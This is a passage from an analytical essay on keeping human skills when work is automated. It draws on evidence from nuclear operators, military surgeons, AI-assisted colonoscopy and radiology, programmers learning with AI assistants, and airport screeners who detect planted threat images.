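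Proficiency requirements may also vary more between plants. Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53* lists a section on training, examination and a "proficiency program". The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 would have let each plant design its own programme for keeping operators proficient, subject to approval, instead of requiring a fixed number of shifts.

The older rules are changing too. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, and the NRC lists Part 55 among the rules affected. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a September 2026 proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" at both existing and new plants. The final version is due by 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). A separate rule for microreactors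 (very small reactors) is due in January.

Cost is one argument for relaxing the requirements. A conventional plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift, or one for every 250 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt plant. The same crew at a 5-megawatt microreactor would mean one for every 1.25 megawatts, which could make the electricity too expensive to sell.

At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly, and the operators made the accident far worse by overriding it. If a reactor can cool itself and people cannot easily interfere, the public may be safer with operators who do less. The competence rule could then require only that they monitor the plant and recognise when to call for help.

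The case against relaxing the rules is that the designers may be wrong about how the plant will behave. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that many of the new designs are not clearly safer than existing reactors. If an accident falls outside the designers' analysis, operators may have to improvise with less training and practice for it than today's crews have.

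Simulators will also be least trustworthy when a design is new. Part 55 allows companies to check a simulator against either the actual or the predicted performance of the plant, but for the first reactor of its kind, only predictions are available. If those predictions are wrong, operators will learn the designers' mistake from the simulator, much as airline simulators misrepresented stalls for lack of flight data. Early operators would then need time at the real plant to discover how it differs from the simulator, even if later crews could learn this from a corrected one.

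Automation does not always reduce live practice. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. If each reactor stopped for refuelling every two years, a plant with all 12 would have a startup about every two months, compared with every two years at a single-reactor plant. An operator at the NuScale plant might get more practice at starting a reactor, despite working in a smaller crew with more automation. Operators of a microreactor that ran for years without refuelling would get almost no such practice, even if they worked every required shift.

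## Military surgeons in peacetime

Military surgeons can work full time and still get little practice at what they would have to do in a war. A general surgeon near a battlefield may have to clamp a torn artery, open a chest or choose which of several casualties to operate on first. In peacetime the same surgeon treats soldiers, their families and retirees, who are far more likely to need a hernia repaired.

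The US military has 46 hospitals that admit patients overnight, but only one Level I trauma centre, the highest grade for treating severe injuries. These figures come from *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Officials told the GAO that military hospitals typically do not see burns or gunshot and stab wounds, the civilian injuries most like those of battle.

Deployment does not always provide practice either. *Clinical utilization of deployed military surgeons* (2021) found that surgeons sent to Africa seldom operated, so some may have lost more skill than colleagues who stayed behind.

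### Counting operations

The US military estimates how ready its surgeons are with a score named after the "knowledge, skills and abilities" (KSA) they need in war. Military surgeons and the American College of Surgeons listed 487 of these for general surgeons and linked them to more than 2,000 of the codes that hospitals use to record procedures, according to Uniformed Services University's *‘KSA’ metrics will improve military surgeons’ readiness* (2021). Surgeons earn points for each operation based on its complexity and relevance to war surgery. A general surgeon needs 14,000 points a year.

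*Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of operations of each type and the points they earned. Dividing the points by the number of operations gives the average points per operation for each type.

| Operation | Points each | Number needed for 14,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix removal | 146 | 96 |
| Gallbladder removal | 114 | 123 |
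| Breast removal | 97 | 145 |
| Groin hernia repair | 67 | 209 |
| Weight-loss surgery | 65 | 216 |

A surgeon could therefore reach the threshold by removing about two appendixes a week, without ever treating a gunshot wound. Removing an appendix uses some of the skills needed to treat one, but the score is valid only if such operations also keep a surgeon ready for much worse injuries.

The threshold's designers set it at the 70th percentile of workload among deployed surgical teams in 2011, the busiest year of the recent wars. It does not measure how much practice a surgeon needs to operate safely. To find that out, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes among surgeons with different scores.

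The score also doesn't measure how well a surgeon operates. Someone who removes 96 appendixes badly earns as many points as someone who removes them well, so the military is using a measure of participation as evidence of competence.

The military does not rely on the score alone. The Military Health System's *Combat Casualty Care KSAs* (2018) told commanders that the scores could inform their decisions but did not determine who was ready to deploy. *Combat Casualty Care Team* (2020) lists the Navy's requirements for general surgeons, which include a written exam every three years as well as the 14,000 points. The Defense Health Agency (2026), which runs the military's hospitals, pairs the score with a knowledge test and courses in trauma procedures that surgeons seldom perform.

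### Too few cases to go round

Most general surgeons fall well short of the threshold. Dalton, Remick and colleagues (2022) found in *Analysis of Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* that 16.7 percent (97 surgeons) met it in 2015 and 10.1 percent (68 surgeons) met it in 2019. Over the same period, the number of relevant operations in military hospitals fell by 25.6 percent, and the points surgeons earned from them fell by 19.1 percent.

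These figures imply that the military had about 580 general surgeons in 2015 and 670 in 2019, so more surgeons were sharing fewer operations. In 2019, operations at military hospitals were worth 5.79 million points. Even if military surgeons had performed all of those operations and divided them to get as many surgeons as possible to 14,000 points, only about 410 could have reached it. A commander who enforced the threshold strictly would have had to leave most of the surgeons at home.

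Many patients who could have given military surgeons practice were treated in civilian hospitals. In 2019, civilian hospitals treating people covered by the military's health insurance generated 21.7 million points, almost four times as many as the military's own hospitals. *Clinical Readiness Program* (2021), which describes the first trials of the score, suggested bringing the most useful operations back to military hospitals, treating a wider range of patients, or forming partnerships with civilian hospitals.

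The pandemic made the shortage worse. Schoenfeld and colleagues compared March to September 2020 with the same months of the previous three years, using a selection of common operations on adults under 65. Points fell by 36 percent in military hospitals and by 15 percent in civilian ones.

The share of general surgeons with enough suitable cases was still only about 10 percent in March 2025, according to *Military medical system unprepared for future conflict, experts say* (Jowers, 2025). Neurosurgeons may be in an even worse position. *Two of Forty-Six* (Womack, 2026) reports a study in which two of 46 neurosurgeons reached the neurosurgery threshold of 8,000 points in 2022.

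### Deaths after days away from the operating room

These figures measure how much surgeons operate, which matters for patients only if surgeons get worse when they operate less. The best evidence that they do comes from civilian heart surgery.

*The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (Hockenberry and Helmchen, 2014) studied 56,315 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. In a bypass, the surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. About 27 in every 1,000 patients died before leaving hospital. The researchers estimated how the risk of death changed with each extra day since the surgeon had last operated on any inpatient.

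| Patients | Extra deaths per 1,000 for each day away | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 2.5% |
| Emergency admissions | 2.0 | 5.0% |
| Patients of surgeons with at least 100 bypasses a year | 1.7 | 6.8% |
| Emergency patients of those surgeons | 4.0 | 11.4% |

Surgeons returning from a break might start with easy cases, which would hide a loss of skill, or with urgent ones, which would exaggerate it. Hockenberry and Helmchen adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses, recent heart attacks and number of blocked vessels. They also compared each surgeon's results after longer gaps with the same surgeon's results after shorter ones, so the estimates do not simply reflect better results among busier surgeons.

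Emergency patients provide a stronger check, because surgeons on call have little choice about whom they treat. The effect was larger for these patients, but it should have been smaller if it arose only because returning surgeons took on the sickest people first. The length of the gap also had no clear relation to how many other illnesses patients had. Differences between patients that were missing from the hospital records could still explain the effect, but only if they were unrelated to the differences the researchers could see.

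Days since a heart surgeon's last operation of any kind mattered more than days since the last bypass, which suggests that other surgery helps to maintain the skill. This supports giving military surgeons points for ordinary operations in the KSA score, although a heart surgeon's other work is much closer to a bypass than an appendix removal is to a blast injury.

The other result suggests which skill suffers. Patients' costs fell by about 0.6 percent for each day their surgeon had been away, even after the researchers accounted for deaths. Slower or clumsier surgeons should have raised costs, because their patients would have needed more treatment. Hockenberry and Helmchen infer that surgeons were missing complications they would otherwise have noticed and treated. Similarly, Casner's airline pilots could still fly by hand but lost track of the flight. The evidence for surgeons is indirect,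 however, because hospital bills do not record what a surgeon noticed.

The average gap was two days, and most were shorter than a week. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Helmchen put the effect at about 70 more deaths per 100,000 patients for each day away, and the presenters then supposed that a month off would have a big effect. The data do not support extending the daily figure to a month. For emergency patients of the busiest surgeons, doing so would imply 12 extra deaths in every 100, which is hard to believe.

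Hockenberry and Helmchen describe an earlier study in Taiwan that included longer breaks from bypass surgery. Compared with gaps of up to two days, deaths were 11 to 14 percent higher after breaks of 3 to 14 days and 22 percent higher after longer ones. The risk rose with time away, but much less than proportionally. Part of the daily effect may come from surgeons losing touch with the team and the ward rather than forgetting how to operate.

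*The effect of time between procedures upon the proficiency gain period* covers gaps closer to those of a military surgeon. It examines 1,696 keyhole operations in which 148 surgeons removed the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and stomach. The average gap between a surgeon's operations was 64 days, and the longest was almost a year. Deaths within 30 days of surgery were more common when the gap exceeded about 80 days. But these surgeons were still learning the operation, and those who performed it rarely may have worked in less experienced hospitals.

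Surgeons with more experience also tend to get higher skill ratings, at least when experience is counted over a whole career. For *Evaluating the evaluators*, 48 surgeons submitted videos of themselves performing robot-assisted gallbladder or hernia operations, and reviewers scored the videos without knowing who was operating. Surgeons who had done more of these operations scored higher, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.54, but there was no clear relationship among those with fewer than 50 cases. Because the study counted career experience, whereas the KSA score counts only the past year, it is better evidence that surgeons learn by operating than that they deteriorate when they stop.

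Deployments could provide a more direct test, because the military chooses the dates and surgeons may be away for months. Researchers could compare each surgeon's patients before and after a deployment, with the same adjustments as in Pennsylvania. The pandemic is less useful because hospitals postponed many operations, so patients may have been sicker when operations resumed. Schoenfeld and colleagues also measured the lost work but not how later patients fared.

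### What simulators can replace

Surgical simulators range from a box with instruments and a camera to a computer model of a patient's organs. Several randomised trials show that the skills beginners learn on simulators carry over to real operations.

In 2002 Seymour and colleagues reported a trial with 16 surgical trainees, half of whom had practised on a virtual-reality simulator until they matched experts' scores. When removing a patient's gallbladder, the simulator-trained half separated it from the liver 29 percent faster and made far fewer errors than the other trainees. In a Danish trial from 2009, Larsen's team tested 24 trainee gynaecologists on their first keyhole removal of a fallopian tube. Those who had used a simulator scored a median of 33 points, against 23 for the others, and took 12 minutes instead of 24. The team judged the simulator group as good as trainees who had done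 20 to 50 keyhole operations.

In 2011, Zendejas and colleagues followed 50 trainees through 219 hernia repairs and measured patient outcomes. Trainees who had first mastered the repair on a simulator were about six and a half minutes faster, and their patients had fewer complications and overnight stays. This is better evidence than the CPR trials provide that simulator training transfers to real work, because the study tested trainees on real patients and found that those patients benefited.

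All three trials tested learners on a single routine operation with a senior surgeon at hand. They mostly measured technique, such as handling tissue without tearing it. A war surgeon also has to make decisions, such as whether to finish repairing a wounded bowel or just stop the bleeding and close the abdomen, then operate again once the patient is stable. A simulator could present such choices, but these trials do not show whether practising them would improve a surgeon's decisions about a real casualty.

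There is less evidence on maintaining a skill. In 2006 Stefanidis and colleagues found that medical students who kept practising keyhole stitching on a model retained the skill better than students who stopped, but they tested the students on the same kind of model. *Trachomatous trichiasis surgeons appreciate using HEAD START for extended training* is closer to the military's problem. It followed 28 surgeons who treat eyelashes that turn inward and scratch the eye, and who sometimes have few patients. Assessors watched them operate on patients before and after the study.

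| Group | Surgeons | Score before, out of 20 | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended simulator practice | 15 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| Comparison | 13 | 11.6 | 12.2 |

The surgeons with extra practice improved more on average, but by less than one point. That difference could easily be chance, because individual changes ranged from −3 to +8 points in their group and from −9 to +4 in the comparison group.

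Simulators could test surgeons' skills as well as maintain them, but only if the scores distinguish good surgeons from less experienced ones. In *Validation of a novel virtual reality simulation system*, 44 surgeons performed part of a simulated bowel operation. Those who had done at least 100 keyhole operations scored higher than the rest on efficiency, but not on the total score or the other three measures. An expert could therefore lose a good deal of skill before such a test detected it.

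### The surgeons at Kabul airport

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber attacked crowds at Kabul airport during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Twelve American surgeons treated 60 casualties. *Putting the ready in readiness* (Andreatta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of that care with the surgeons' records from before they deployed.

The surgeons had met the benchmarks for knowledge and recent operations, but their first scores on a test of procedural skills fell short. Regular operating had therefore not been enough to prepare them for trauma procedures. They retrained in a course until all of them passed the test. Some may have been learning the procedures for the first time, since only three of the 12 had deployed before and most military surgeons are not trauma specialists.

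Andreatta and colleagues concluded that the surgeons provided high-quality care and that the results confirmed a link between the readiness measures and performance. The second conclusion goes too far, because they calculated effect sizes between the average readiness scores and the average rating of care. These measure the difference between two averages, not whether surgeons with higher scores treated patients better. The study also had no comparison group of surgeons who had deployed without retraining. The results show that surgeons with little or no war experience can perform well after this preparation, but not which part of the preparation mattered.

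### Borrowing patients from civilian hospitals

To give surgeons more practice on real patients, the military sends many of them to civilian hospitals, especially trauma centres in large cities. Some work there full time, some divide their weeks between a civilian and a military hospital, and others visit for two or three weeks, often just before deployment. A short visit, like refresher training for a pilot whose rating has lapsed, suits a surgeon with a known departure date, but it is little help if war starts without warning.

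Civilian work can raise a surgeon's score considerably. *Case Volume and Readiness to Deploy* (Sheldon, Bozzay and Brown, 2023) examined the 2,348 operations that nine surgeons from one military hospital performed in 2021. The surgeons earned an average of 11,391 points for their work at that hospital, and only three reached the 14,000-point threshold. Operations elsewhere, through training agreements and off-duty jobs, raised the average to 17,765 and the number of surgeons who reached the threshold to seven. Womack cites another study in which two trauma shifts a month supplied more than 80 percent of the points a surgeon needs in a year.

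The type of work changes too. *Optimizing combat readiness for military surgeons without trauma fellowship training* (2023) followed one Navy surgeon who divided 156 operations between three hospitals over 11 months. The surgeon earned 5,954 points at the civilian trauma centre and 2,707 at the Navy hospital, and the trauma centre also provided more emergencies than the military hospitals. The score has a weakness, because it depends on how the work is counted. The surgeon's work at the third hospital, run by the Army, earned 5,278 points by one method and 3,297 by another.

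In *Military-Civilian Partnership Surgeon Performance Analysis*, Arcieri, Cobler-Lichter and colleagues (2026) counted how often two Army surgeons at a Miami trauma centre performed tasks from the Army's list of what a war surgeon must be able to do. One surgeon performed 2,020 of these tasks in 48 months, about 42 a month, and the other performed 1,358 in 42 months, about 32 a month. The most common task was an ultrasound scan for internal bleeding, and the most common operation was opening the abdomen. Arcieri and colleagues did not analyse how these counts relate to patients' outcomes and left that to future research.

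National records of military staff's work in civilian hospitals are incomplete. GAO found that about 2,300 staff from military hospitals recorded 723,800 hours in civilian hospitals between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. That is about 315 hours each, or eight working weeks over five years, excluding people posted to civilian hospitals full time. The Defense Health Agency did not know how many partnerships existed. In the year to April 2025, 128 doctors reported at least 40 hours in one kind of partnership, but the agency had records of what they did there for only 53 of them.

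The auditors recommended collecting better data on what doctors do in these placements, which would show whether surgeons are getting more practice. The military would also need to link that practice to skill tests or patients' outcomes to know whether it was making surgeons better.

Huckman and Pisano studied heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals, using patient deaths to measure performance. Surgeons did better at a hospital when they operated there more often, but extra operations at other hospitals did not significantly improve their results there. Part of their performance seems to have depended on familiar colleagues, equipment and routines. A military surgeon who improves in Miami may lose some of the benefit in a field hospital. Some partnerships address this by training the surgeon, nurses and medics together, so that at least the team is the same.

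### Practice outside the institution that needs the skill

A military surgeon can get live practice in a hospital run by another organisation, whereas a nuclear operator must work shifts at the plant. This difference affects the argument that a rule requiring people to stay competent implicitly requires them to take part in real decisions. Even if only real cases preserve a skill, the institution that needs the skill does not have to provide them. A company that automates a task could send its staff to work for another organisation where people still do it. Some real decisions would still have to be left to people, but not necessarily by that company.

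Military surgeons can keep up their skills in civilian hospitals because American cities regularly have gunshot victims and the hospitals need people to treat them. Airlines could not easily make a similar arrangement for their pilots, since their competitors fly equally automated aircraft. If every organisation in an industry adopts the same machine, none will have manual work to share, and a regulator who wants people to practise on real work will have to require some organisation to keep some of it manual.

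Placements also take time away from other work. One military hospital told GAO that it had not used its partnership for seven months because it was short-staffed. At another partnership, the first visiting surgeons could only watch because they did not yet have permission to treat patients. An employer that has automated a task to cut staff may also struggle to spare people to practise elsewhere, and the host must be willing to let them make decisions.

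## Endoscopists and airport screeners: whether working beside a machine counts as practice

Many people whose work is partly automated still handle every real case. A doctor searching a patient's bowel for growths may have software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. If such work preserves unaided skill, an employer can automate part of a task and still meet a rule that staff stay competent, at almost no extra cost. If it doesn't, people could lose a skill while appearing to use it every day, and nobody would think to give them the retraining an airline gives a pilot who returns from a long absence.

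### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths while slowly withdrawing it. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

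*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did many colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

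| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The fall in the detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

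Critics have focused on other changes between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustment missed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

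Busier doctors may also have hurried. Endoscopists who withdraw the camera more slowly tend to find more, and Zhou points out that the study did not report withdrawal times. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this omission and the change in patients.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the other two measures, which showed no statistically significant fall. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, but with a wider margin of error. Advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

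Two other figures are more damaging. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but it could also be explained by the later patients having fewer adenomas. Much of the decline came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. If they had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 26 percent. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the large falls at the centres that started highest.

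Lack of practice is a poor explanation even if the fall was real. The doctors did an average of 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the first period and at least 34 in the second, and skill built over decades should not fade in three months at that rate. A change in how they looked at the screen is more plausible. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when software was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark might keep waiting when the software is off. If so, the remedy would be to change how they search, since doing unaided cases had not prevented the problem.

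van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to tasks the software does not do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is genuine.

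### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

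| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software on, but their performance afterwards was almost the same as before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed, but there were only six of them. The result is compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

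Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured. But doctors at a Japanese hospital also worked both with and without AI, which was installed in half of the endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there over three years and found no decline in the rooms without the software. Doctors who started with high detection rates even improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that it came from one hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team.

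The choice of measure may account for some of the disagreement. The Norwegian count excluded the smallest growths, which are the easiest to overlook, and a study of chest scans suggests that this exclusion matters. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months reread 980 scans that they had first reported before they had it. They reported nodules (small spots in the lung) in 37.8 percent of the scans originally, 26.5 percent when the AI was first taken away, and 43.2 percent after three months without it. Most of the change involved nodules no more than 5 millimetres across.

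Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which nodules were real, so the radiologists' willingness to report a doubtful spot may have changed rather than their ability to see it. The final figure was higher than the original one, which supports this reading. The radiologists had also seen the same scans three months earlier. Still, if the dip was genuine, it went away without retraining, so it would mainly be a problem in the first weeks after a system fails.

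Finding more small growths isn't necessarily better for patients. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East point out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by marking trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers were few (16 with the software and 31 without) and averaged two centimetres across, so differences between patients are a likelier explanation than missed cancers.

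Regular days without AI would be a weak participation rule, and how many more adenomas doctors would miss on those days depends on how much the software helps. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US hospitals for veterans. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where the software was available and fell slightly elsewhere, a relative gain of about 5 points. At that rate, a doctor who did one colonoscopy in ten without AI would miss adenomas in roughly one extra patient in 200. In Norway, where experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, working without it would have led to no extra misses.

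### Programmers learning something new

All of these endoscopists could already do the job before they began using the software. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability that someone once had. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the ability, and a comparison of performance before and after will not reveal this. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, for instance, performed about as well at the end of the trial as at the start. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether they would have improved without the software or had already reached a plateau.

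*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers were asked to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other half coded by hand. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent, and those who had the assistant averaged 50 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check a machine's work. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

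People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. The AI company Anthropic published an account of the experiment, with scores for six patterns of use that the researchers identified from screen recordings.

| How participants used the assistant | Number | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
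| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with one or two questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with, so telling everyone to do the same might not give everyone the higher score.

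In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people who delegate learn less from each task, but argues that they may complete enough extra tasks to make up for it. He also notes that the study's assistant used GPT-4o, an old model by then, and that about half of the AI group spent much of their time retyping its code by hand. A better assistant would probably have saved more time, but it would also have made complete delegation easier, which was one of the low-scoring patterns of use.

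Participants took the quiz minutes after a task of about half an hour, so the experiment did not test what people remember months later, or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. It is relevant to the successors that Bainbridge worried about. An experienced endoscopist whose detection has slipped may recover within weeks, but someone who never learned needs the full training.

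### Why people miss what they rarely see

An endoscopist finds an adenoma in perhaps every third or fourth patient. An airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags all day and may never see a bomb, so the screener gets constant live practice at searching bags but almost none at finding bombs.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed how much people's performance in a visual search depends on how often the target appears. They had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures designed to resemble X-rays of luggage, and varied only how often a tool was present.

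| Pictures containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, people gave up searching sooner. Wolfe's team later found that people also demanded stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. They could still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as before. Some misses were slips by people who had got into the rhythm of answering "no". When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect of rarity nearly vanished, but much of it remained when Wolfe's group did the same with more realistic images of luggage.

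Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists there missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

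The radiologists had the skill but used it less fully when they expected to find nothing. To save time, an examiner enforcing a competence rule would normally fill a test with many cancers, and so could pass people who miss cancers more than twice as often in their daily work as in the test. More live practice will not solve this, because the rarity of targets in live work causes the extra misses.

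### Weapons that are not there

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports plant fake ones. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which X-rays the software has altered. If the screener reports the planted threat, a message identifies it as artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reveals the miss. Screeners get prompt feedback on a decision they believed to be real, and supervisors learn how often each screener misses a planted threat during ordinary work.

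The best evidence that frequent targets help comes from short bursts of practice. Wolfe's team found that volunteers who practised with many targets and full feedback stayed more willing to report a target when they returned to a long run of pictures with few targets. In 2013 the team tried this with 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final assessment. In the first three blocks, at most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth block, but the screeners found more of them than they had in the first three.

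Because the fifth block came straight after the burst, the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts a whole shift. All the screeners also had the same sequence of blocks, so some of the improvement may have come from practice in general. It is harder to show that planted images help people find real weapons, since nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss. Undercover tests are the closest substitute. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had worked with planted images for years. Some of those failures involved searches of people rather than bags, so not all of them count against planted images.

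Planted images may also train people to recognise those particular images. Smith, Redford and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers became good at spotting objects they had seen repeatedly, but did much worse when new examples of the same categories appeared. The players of the naval war game had the same trouble with an unfamiliar mission. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in a mobile phone game about airport security. Players found more than nine in ten of the items that appeared in over 1 percent of bags, but only about a quarter of the rarest. Planting pistols every day may therefore do little to help a screener notice an unusual bomb.

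### Planted cases in medicine and in checking AI

The mammogram experiment shows that a hospital can plant cases among real ones. The hospital needs old scans with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or years of follow-up, and must attach convincing names, dates and earlier images. It also has to intercept the radiologist's report before anyone writes to the fictitious patient. Planting cases in colonoscopies is much harder because the doctor is moving a camera through a real person. Software would have to draw a false growth that stayed in place as the view changed, then mark it as fake before the doctor tried to cut it out.

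Planting enough cases to make cancer seem common would take a lot of radiologists' time. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. To raise the share to 10 percent, a hospital would have to plant about 106 mammograms showing cancer for every 1,000 real ones, adding more than a tenth to radiologists' work. If this cut missed cancers from 30 to 12 percent, they would find about one more real cancer per 1,000 women. They would probably also report more doubtful cases, and each extra percentage point of false alarms would mean calling back about ten healthy women per 1,000 screened. Reading a short set of mammograms with many cancers before a shift would take less time, but it carries the same risk of false alarms.

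Measuring skill takes fewer planted cases. If someone misses 30 percent of cancers, a supervisor needs about 80 planted ones to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At two a week, that takes about 40 weeks.

Planted cases can test two abilities when people work with AI. If the AI is off, they test whether someone can find a cancer unaided. Testing whether someone notices the AI's mistakes requires leaving it on and planting a mistake, such as a scan with a known cancer left unmarked. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent.

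The same method could work for people who review code written by AI. A supervisor would insert a bug into some of the code, record where it was, and promptly tell the reviewer whether they had caught it. If the reviewer missed it, an automatic block would have to stop it from reaching users. The planted bugs would also need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, but a supervisor can copy only the kinds of errors that someone has already caught. And because models change often, bugs collected from last year's model could train people to look for the wrong things.

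Radiologists can get unaided practice more easily by reading each scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung scans, argues that this order preserves their diagnostic skill. Reading in this order added an average of 78 seconds per scan, although the studies varied so much that the true added time is uncertain. The first reading works as a shadow decision if the radiologist has to record it, and patients still benefit from the AI. However, people may read less carefully when they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Mixing in test scans with cancers that the AI leaves unmarked would give radiologists a reason to keep looking.

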